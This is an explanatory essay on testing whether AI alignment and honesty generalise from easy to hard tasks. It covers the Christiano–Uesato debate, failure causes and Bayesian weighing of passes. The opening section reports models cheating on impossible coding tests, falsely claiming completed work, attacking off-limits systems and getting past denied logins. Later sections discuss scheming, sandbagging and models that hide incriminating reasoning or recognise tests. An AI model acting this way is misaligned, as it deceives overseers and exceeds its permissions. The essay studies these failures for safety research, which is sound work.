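In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues cited two results from such tests as evidence that these problems seem to get worse on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed such a task in 29% of its answers. OpenAI later reported on harder hacking exercises in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives further figures for coding:

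| Model | Behaviour measured | Rate | Rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 45% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Falsely claiming to have completed an impossible coding task | 29% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacking off-limits systems during very hard or impossible hacking tasks | 55.4% | – |
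| GPT-6 Astra | Attacking off-limits systems during very hard or impossible hacking tasks | 0% | – |

Telling Claude Mythos Preview not to cheat roughly halved its cheating rate, so the model could have avoided much of the cheating. But such instructions don't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with an instruction against cheating. On the same tasks, the instruction lowered Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%.

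In OpenAI's hacking exercises, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden text. For the hardest exercises, the researchers put a second hidden text in the surrounding test system, where it was easier to reach but off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits system in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same evaluation.

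This is closer to a test of generalisation than the coding figures are, because OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training but had not built training tasks to match this evaluation. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that the effect of that training generalised to very hard tasks. The comparison is not an easy-to-hard test, because Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in many ways and OpenAI did not confine the training to easy tasks. OpenAI also warns that the evaluation covers only two off-limits services in one unusual kind of exercise.

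Astra also misreported its work less often. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that didn't work, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. These tests differ from the one that produced GPT-5.5's 29% rate, so the ratios don't show how far that rate has fallen.

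Astra still broke some rules. When it met a barrier during office work, such as a denied login, it looked for a way around it in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so researchers who rely on reading that reasoning may miss some of its misbehaviour.

The high rates come from tests designed to provoke cheating, so they are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Even so, cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours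 for the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

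## What a failure or a pass shows about alignment

When a model does well on easy tasks but badly on hard ones, what the failure shows about alignment and how to fix it both depend on the cause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives the example of two deceptive models, one that lies under pressure and one that lies because it is instructed to. They deceive through different mechanisms, so a fix for one may not work on the other.

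### Six possible causes

| Cause | Pattern across levels and models | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Scores fall as tasks get harder, and larger models hold out longer; errors are scattered | Train a copy on hard tasks and see whether it also scores poorly |
| Unclear question | Failures cluster around certain wordings or kinds of question, at any level | Reword the question or show what kind of answer is wanted |
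| Competing feature | Errors follow a cue in the prompt, even on easy tasks once the cue is wrong | Remove or reverse the cue |
| Instrumental policy | Errors begin where graders go wrong, and match the graders' beliefs more closely in larger models | Compare errors with the graders' recorded answers, with no cue in the prompt |
| Reward that pays for bluffing | One uncheckable answer takes over during reinforcement learning, at levels where honest attempts often fail | Change the payoffs and train again |
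| Deliberate concealment | Results depend on whether the model recognises a test, not on difficulty alone | No dependable check; training on hard tasks and disguising the test both help |

Failing a task for lack of ability is not evidence of misalignment, so experimenters should rule out that explanation first. If the copy trained on hard tasks also scores poorly, the model probably can't do them. Repeated sampling is a check that takes less compute, because a model may be able to find the right answer even if it is more likely to give another. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's examples, a function should return a term of an arithmetic progression, but a changed constant makes it return 7 instead of 9. The code model answered that the function was correct when it always chose its most probable next word, but three of eight answers sampled with some randomness included an input that exposed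 the bug. The model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so it could not have learned to bluff from rewards.

Repeated sampling works only where a lucky guess is unlikely. A model that chooses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. A probe avoids this problem, and it could still detect the truth in Bottman and Oblomkov's models after their honesty had collapsed. But it may also detect information that the model can't use in its answers.

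A model can also fail because it misunderstands what the experimenters want, even if it has the ability. In a reply to a comment on his 2021 post, Christiano pointed out that a model may use the tone of French sentences to predict text without knowing how to talk about tone in English. Experimenters can show it a few answers about the tone of English sentences, which any English speaker can check. If its answers about French then become accurate, the original question was probably unclear. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) suggests that misunderstanding needs to be checked separately from ability. It measured how well models identify the task a user wants, and found that 39% of the variance between models on this measure was unrelated to their ability to do the tasks. The figure was the same for command-line tasks and professional work, though the evidence for professional work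 was weaker.

The quickest way to check whether a model learned a competing feature is to test it on easy tasks again. A model that learned to agree with users will also agree with a wrong user about an easy question, so difficulty didn't cause the failure. On hard tasks, experimenters can reverse the cue, such as which answer the user favors, and see whether the model's answers reverse too.

The instrumental policy is harder to catch because it needs no cue in the prompt. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, and the policy is detectable only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Experimenters can collect such code by planting faults and keeping the samples where engineers miss them. They can also tell the model that a specialist with better tools will grade its answers, which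 gives a model that predicts the grader a reason to change its verdict that an honest model doesn't have.

If the model went through reinforcement learning, experimenters should look for any answer that was rewarded without being checked, such as "I don't know", or a well-formed counterexample that earns partial credit even though it doesn't work. Changing the payoffs and training again shows whether the reward was responsible for the result. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs and lists on their logic puzzles, and gave nothing for an unproved verdict, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout training.

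Deliberate concealment can look like most of the other causes. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that research sabotage is likely to be hard to distinguish from incompetence. Training on hard tasks may bring out the hidden ability, but a model that is concealing it might also resist the training. Experimenters can at least test whether a model contradicts itself. Anthropic describes a method from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which experimenters ask the model a question in a neutral setting and then pressure it to give a different answer. If the model changes its answer, it has said something it apparently doesn't believe, and the experimenters don't have to determine whether it meant to deceive.

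### When a model says something other than what it knows

A model that gives a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one has not necessarily become deceptive in general. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) looked for a link between such errors and general deception. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to work out the gender of bloggers from 400 posts and commit to one answer. It was wrong 29% of the time, sometimes after reasoning that supported the other answer. They trained some copies on the model's own correct answers and others on its wrong ones, then tested all of them on unrelated questions, including some about events the Chinese government censors.

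Training changed the models' behaviour by nearly the same amount whether the answers were true or false. Four of the trained copies used the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, regardless of which answers they were trained on. Africa and Pfau then selected 34 answers that were persuasive but false. A probe found the author's true gender in 74% of these cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more likely to adopt the government's framing, but it had no effect on MASK's test of lying under pressure.

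This result is limited by its small sample and single kind of question, and emergent misalignment shows that bad behavior can sometimes spread widely. Still, the result is a reason to treat a gap between what the probe finds and what the model answers only as evidence that the model isn't reporting something it represents. Showing that the model has a general tendency to deceive takes further tests on unrelated tasks.

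### Finding the cause of an invented failure

Suppose researchers fine-tune three models on four-option science questions from the three easiest of five difficulty levels. In each training question, a user suggests the correct answer. The researchers then score the models on 400 questions from the hardest level, where the user suggests a popular but false answer.

| Model | Floor | Easy-trained score | Ceiling | Supervision gap recovered | Wrong answers that match the popular belief |
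|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 32% | 36% | 0.33 | 36% |
| Middle | 44% | 47% | 62% | 0.17 | 48% |
| Large | 58% | 46% | 84% | −0.46 | 71% |

The small model probably lacks the ability to answer the hard questions. Even after training on hard questions, it gets only 36% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and about a third of its wrong answers match the popular belief, as would happen by chance. Lack of ability doesn't explain the large model's result, because it answers 48 more questions correctly without the easy training than with it.

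On individual questions, the large model gained 32 correct answers and lost 80. Without easy training, it answers those 80 questions correctly on most attempts, and the hard-trained copy gets 74 of them right, so missing ability explains few of the failures. Rewording the questions brings back only 5 correct answers, so unclear questions also explain few of them.

Next the researchers remove the user's suggestion. The model now gets 22 of the 80 right, which suggests that it had learned a competing feature, agreeing with users. Of the 58 answers that are still wrong, 50 match the popular belief, compared with about 19 expected by chance. When the researchers also tell the model that specialists will mark its answers, it gets 34 of the 58 right.

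The instrumental policy fits this pattern well, and it also fits the rise in matching answers from the small model to the large one. But the easy questions came from school science, so the model may instead have learned to answer like a school textbook, and some textbook simplifications are also popular beliefs. Mentioning specialists could then have signalled that a more advanced answer was wanted. Separating these explanations requires hard questions on which the popular belief contradicts both the school textbook and the specialists. If the model still gives the popular answer, it is probably predicting people rather than imitating textbooks.

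A reward for bluffing probably didn't cause this. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, and any reward from earlier in the model's development also affected the untrained copy, which answered these questions correctly. Deliberate concealment remains possible, but that explanation would have to account for why the hidden answers reappear when specialists do the marking.

If the researchers now change the training to remove the habit, they need new questions to test whether the change worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* recommends a held-out test of the same mechanism in a different domain or in new scenarios. The new questions should therefore still be ones where popular belief is wrong, but they could be about law or history, for example.

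### Christiano and Uesato on a negative result

Before anyone had run the French experiment, researchers disagreed about how it would turn out and what a failure would mean. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Jonathan Uesato, a machine-learning researcher, put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%, though he called this a very rough number (*All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*).

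Part of the difference was about what to count as a positive result. Uesato thought the model would probably answer many of the held-out questions correctly and impress a lot of people, but would also give more plausible, incorrect answers than a model trained directly on those questions. He argued that it would be irresponsible to rely on the model for important decisions if a substantial share of its answers were plausible but incorrect. Christiano also had a high standard. For a method that should keep working however capable models become, he wanted answers that reflect everything the system knows.

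Uesato distinguished two reasons to be optimistic about alignment. Optimists about generalisation expect that a model trained with feedback on easier decisions will also do well on decisions nobody can supervise. Optimists about scalable oversight expect people to supervise nearly everything with help from AI. For instance, models could summarise the arguments on both sides of a difficult question or guide people through a long series of smaller questions. Uesato thought a negative result would count against only the first kind of optimism, and Christiano agreed.

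A failed easy-to-hard test is evidence that developers shouldn't train a model on checkable tasks and trust it on the rest. A developer who plans to have people check the hard tasks piece by piece can accept that result without changing the plan.

Christiano usually worked on scalable oversight but thought it would be inadequate in some cases. He suggested combining the two approaches. For example, if a model reliably gives honest answers about what is happening right now, people could use those answers to supervise harder judgements. He also thought honest reports were more likely to generalise than good decisions, because translating a model's knowledge into human terms is the same job every time. Uesato replied that honesty might generalise somewhat better in translation but was unlikely to generalise completely. Christiano answered that this wasn't clear and that "we get to check".

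Uesato and Christiano disagreed more sharply about training for plausible and coherent answers. Uesato feared that it would hide the problem by making the remaining errors harder to spot. A completely honest policy would pass the checks, but so would many coherent policies that are often wrong. Christiano doubted that a model could stay coherent under every investigation without understanding what the words mean to people, and for a model with that understanding, telling the truth might be easiest. Uesato gave plausibility training a less than 1% chance of working without help from generalisation, and Christiano objected that nobody had seriously tried.

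Researchers have since tried related methods, and the results are closer to what Uesato expected. Adding a consistency requirement to a probe trained on easy examples helped only sometimes. When models already tended to agree with users who were wrong, consistency training made them agree more. But these checks were far simpler than the investigation Christiano had in mind, so they are weaker evidence against his idea than against simple versions of it.

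#### Results that are hard to call

Another commenter expected an ambiguous result, because a model's grasp of tone is a matter of degree and training on correct answers about tone teaches it something about tone as well as how to report it. In the commenter's example, both copies of the model give incoherent answers 10% of the time. The copy trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers another 10% of the time, and the other copy does so 17% of the time. The commenter asked what anyone could conclude from these results.

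Christiano said he would tentatively call it a negative result, but he wanted to see more than one comparison. If the 7-point difference shrinks as models improve, very large models might eliminate it. If it stays constant, that would suggest that capability alone won't help. He would also strengthen the coherence checks to see whether accuracy kept rising or levelled off, and read the cases where only the copy trained on correct answers was right, to see whether the other copy had learned a different rule or reasonably misunderstood the question.

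The commenter also pointed out that a model ten times larger might outperform a smaller one with a better training objective. Christiano accepted that the effects might be small compared with those of model size. He hoped to find at least one setting where generalisation came very close to direct training, or got closer as models grew.

### Whether stronger models will generalise better

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano defended the experiment against deep learning optimists who might blame a negative result on the weakness of today's models. He replied that the experiment deliberately uses subjects where the model's ability already generalises. If a model handles French tone well enough to predict French text but doesn't report the tone truthfully, it isn't obvious that more ability with French would help. Researchers can also add a wider range of questions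 to the pre-training data to make the current model more like a future one. He was sceptical of anyone who accepts that current models generalise poorly from a few categories but expects later models to do better "just because they are smarter".

Some evidence supports him. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which introduced MASK with more than 1,000 scenarios, reports that models don't necessarily become more honest as they get larger. MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy, which matters because larger models know more, so they can look more truthful without being more willing to say what they believe. Clymer and colleagues likewise found that larger reward models did better on ordinary changes but no better on traps.

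It is still reasonable to think that the gap between behaviour on easy and hard tasks will close as models become more capable. A larger model may represent truth more clearly, making it easier for training to use. In Canavan and colleagues' work, a probe trained on comparisons of numbers detected malicious commands much better in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one. More ability can also reduce the incentive to be dishonest, since a model that often finds the bug has less to gain from bluffing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard hacking tasks, but OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks, so greater capability may not be the reason. Researchers can settle the question for a particular behaviour by giving a series of increasingly capable models the same training and checking whether the gap closes.

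### Honest answers in the pre-training data

A pass can also have explanations other than alignment. Christiano's biggest concern about using language models was that people have written many honest answers to questions about French sentences, and few convincing but false ones. A pre-trained model has therefore already been trained on text close to the intended behaviour, and may need only a little further training to reproduce it. There are no such examples for questions that no human has ever answered, which are the ones the test is meant to represent.

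In OpenAI's midtraining experiments, the effect of the documents did not carry over to realistic tasks, which gives some reason to take this seriously. If honest answers in the pre-training data work the same way, they could help a model pass a test about French but help it little with unfamiliar work. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI added a fairly small set of documents about AI, whereas honest explanations of every kind appear throughout the pre-training data.

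Christiano's remedy was to choose a subject that people have not written about. For example, a model could learn to play the computer game StarCraft without any human commentary, then answer questions about what is happening in a match. AISI suggests using languages that AI systems develop among themselves as a stand-in for abilities beyond human understanding. If experimenters control the situations the systems communicate about, they can know what a message refers to even though no human has explained the language.

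Uesato and Christiano disagreed about how much harder such a case would be. Uesato was much more pessimistic about questions involving the lists of numbers that neural networks might pass to each other. People have no intuitions about the grammar of such messages and can't rely on shared Latin roots, so they would struggle to devise consistency checks. Christiano was about as optimistic as he was about French, though he saw other difficulties. Running the same test on a well-documented subject and an undocumented one would show how much a pass depends on familiar text. If a model recovers 90% of the gap on French and 30% on a language that humans never used, the 90% figure is a poor guide to how the model would perform on work that nobody understands.

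### Only a few jumps to learn from

An experimenter can collect thousands of questions at each level, but there may be only three or four levels that differ in how well people can check the answers. More questions make the score at each level more precise but add little information about whether a model will stay honest at the next level. Predicting that requires knowing how often models stay honest when the kind of question changes.

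Suppose that each jump has the same probability *f* of breaking a model's honesty, and that the jumps are independent. The chance of passing *n* jumps in a row is

*P*(pass all *n*) = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A model with a failure rate *f* of 0.63 would still pass three jumps in a row about 5% of the time. Three passes therefore rule out only failure rates above 63%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 passes without a failure. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the jump to work that nobody can check as a random draw from the same set as the others.

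*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* says that its categories may be a poor match for the difference between questions people can and can't answer. Christiano was less worried about this than about pre-training. He thought researchers could learn when generalisation tends to happen, then check whether unanswerable questions differ in ways that affect it. Experimenters who are worried about the mismatch can start with splits closer to the one between answerable and unanswerable questions, such as harder reading levels, or translations of technical language that most bilingual people don't know.

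A model can pass every available level and fail on the next without being deceptive. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this can happen just because training optimised an incomplete criterion. They add that the quality of the criterion matters more as models become more capable. For example, a rule that agrees with honesty on four levels may be incomplete in a way that only the fifth level exposes.

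### Sudden change beyond the last tested level

If scores fall slowly from level to level, it is risky to assume that they will keep falling slowly on harder levels. AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that training data determine a model's behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs they contain, and infinitely many functions fit the same data while differing elsewhere. The function a model learns depends on its architecture, the training algorithm and the order of the data, among other things. Researchers have seen sudden jumps in ability and periods of training that shape a model permanently, but they have no concise theory that predicts them. AISI adds that most explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are stories that researchers tell afterwards.

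Bottman and Oblomkov's rule for bluffing shows how a gradual change can produce an abrupt one. Suppose developers train a model at each of five levels and pay 1.4 times as much for a confirmed bug as for the verdict that a program is correct. The success rate falls by 8 points from each level to the next:

| Level | Success rate of honest attempts | Success rate × 1.4 | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
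| 1 | 0.96 | 1.34 | Honest attempts |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.23 | Honest attempts |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.12 | Honest attempts |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.01 | Honest attempts, barely |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.90 | Bluffing |

After enough training, the model might be almost entirely honest at the first four levels, so experimenters who charted only its honesty would get no warning about the fifth. If they knew the rule and charted its success rate, they would see the product approaching 1. Extrapolation is therefore safer when experimenters know which quantity drives the behaviour and measure it directly. Nobody has yet found an equally simple rule for honesty that carries over without further training.

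### Models that recognise the test

Easy-to-hard tests can be easy for a model to recognise, because they often consist of exam questions with definite answers and may repeat the same format hundreds of times. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can also infer who wrote a text from subtle clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a pass shows only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

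The extreme case is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. AISI describes the worst outcome of training as a model that developers can't tell apart from an aligned one until they deploy it. Such a model would answer honestly on both easy and hard tasks, even if the test had more difficulty levels, because it could work out that the experimenters have the answers.

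Christiano expected simple forms of the instrumental policy to appear well before this kind of deception. One reader of his post objected that a model might have read that certain strategies help with almost any goal, and that following this advice might be as easy to learn as pleasing people. Christiano offered to bet strongly against this. He argued that a model whose answers people rate gets many direct examples of what they approve of, whereas its knowledge of strategy comes from scattered things it has read. It would also still need a model of its graders to carry out the strategy.

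If Christiano is right about the order, successive models should show signs of pleasing the grader before one can hide its aims, so experimenters who start with weaker models have a chance to see those signs. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. They warn that techniques that work under these conditions may not work on models that exceed human ability.

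Experimenters can make a test harder for a model to recognise by hiding the questions among ordinary work, and compare the results with those of an openly labelled test. They can also check whether their methods would detect concealment by trying them on password-locked models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. AISI mentions these models, which researchers have used to study deliberate underperformance. If an experimenter who doesn't know the password applies the six checks to a locked model and concludes that it lacks the ability, the same checks can't rule out concealment in other models.

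### Tasks that nobody can grade

Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on a pass. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and help judge whether the next generation of agents is safe. Even if the agents aren't scheming, their research may contain mistakes that people systematically miss. Training the agents on human approval would make this worse, because the remaining mistakes would be the ones people are least likely to catch.

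One response is to train the agents on an easier task and rely on them to generalise to the intended one. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task the training proxy and the intended one the true task. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned what drives models' behaviour, which would also help it design experiments. But if the existing evaluations don't measure honesty reliably, the agent has learned to predict the results of flawed evaluations.

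Nobody can score the agent on the true task, so an easy-to-hard test measures only how well training transfers to a stand-in. To draw a conclusion about the true task, evaluators also have to judge how similar the two tasks are, which they can't determine from the test score.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes a mistaken judgement. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

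Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict how behaviour transfers from a proxy without having to grade the true task. Or they could get better at grading the true task, for example through debates between AI systems in which a person judges one crucial step. Developers could then train on the proxy, which is easier to grade, and use the debates to check whether the training carried over to the true task.

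Neither route is ready. Theories of generalisation do not yet make such predictions for large models. Breaking a task into parts still leaves some that need difficult judgements, and current methods don't combine uncertain, related pieces of evidence well. Easy-to-hard experiments can help with the first route if researchers vary one condition at a time and record their predictions before the results come in, as Bottman and Oblomkov did for their depth-3 puzzles.

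#### Experiments on completed research

To make the stand-in more realistic, Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results but the model does not. The experimenters could train copies of an agent on different proxies, such as predicting the results of published evaluations or finding planted errors, and see which copies do best on the solved problems. Using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs would make more problems available, because more research has appeared since those cutoffs.

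In another proposal, experimenters would give an agent the documents, meeting notes and code from the middle of a finished project and compare its next steps with those the human researchers took. This would test judgements that exam questions don't, such as which result to distrust or which experiment to run next. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist can't. Non-specialists would supervise the training, and specialists would score the results.

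These tasks are much closer to the work in question than college science is, but they have their own bias. They come from projects that people managed to finish and whose results they could eventually recognise as right or wrong, so they exclude problems that nobody has solved or whose accepted answers are still mistaken. Using older models also makes it harder to study the most capable ones, which may be the first to behave differently.

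### How much a pass should count

A pass is still evidence of alignment, but its strength depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to fail. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model follows the instrumental policy, that half of such models would fail the test, and that honest models always pass. After one pass, the probability that the model follows the instrumental policy falls to 33%. If only a tenth of such models would fail, it falls to 47%.

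Experimenters can estimate the catch rate by training some models to give the popular answer whenever specialists disagree with it, mixing them with honest ones, and asking colleagues who don't know which is which to run the test. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 models, each with a known habit of making mistakes for Bob, which shows that researchers can plant faults in many models. A habit trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so the estimate is probably too high.

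Repeated passes are weaker evidence than they seem if the tests might share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find a model safe but share an unchecked assumption. With the figures above, ten independent passes would lower the probability of the instrumental policy from 50% to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets every misaligned model pass, such as answers that the model saw in pre-training, they would lower it only to about 9%. An eleventh test of the same kind would hardly change the probability, while a test on an undocumented subject, with a different measure of difficulty, could lower it considerably.

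Christiano thought that models learning to give convincing false answers would challenge the most optimistic views of alignment, while repeated success on held-out kinds of knowledge should eventually make pessimists less worried. If current models generalise well, ordinary generalisation failures become less of a concern, which leaves the instrumental policy as the main reason for pessimism. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* noted that people who think about alignment have traditionally assumed that learned goals will generalise badly. The commenter considered this a sensible precaution but wanted data as well as philosophy. Evidence against the assumption would be very good news, and evidence for it could help persuade AI companies to slow down.
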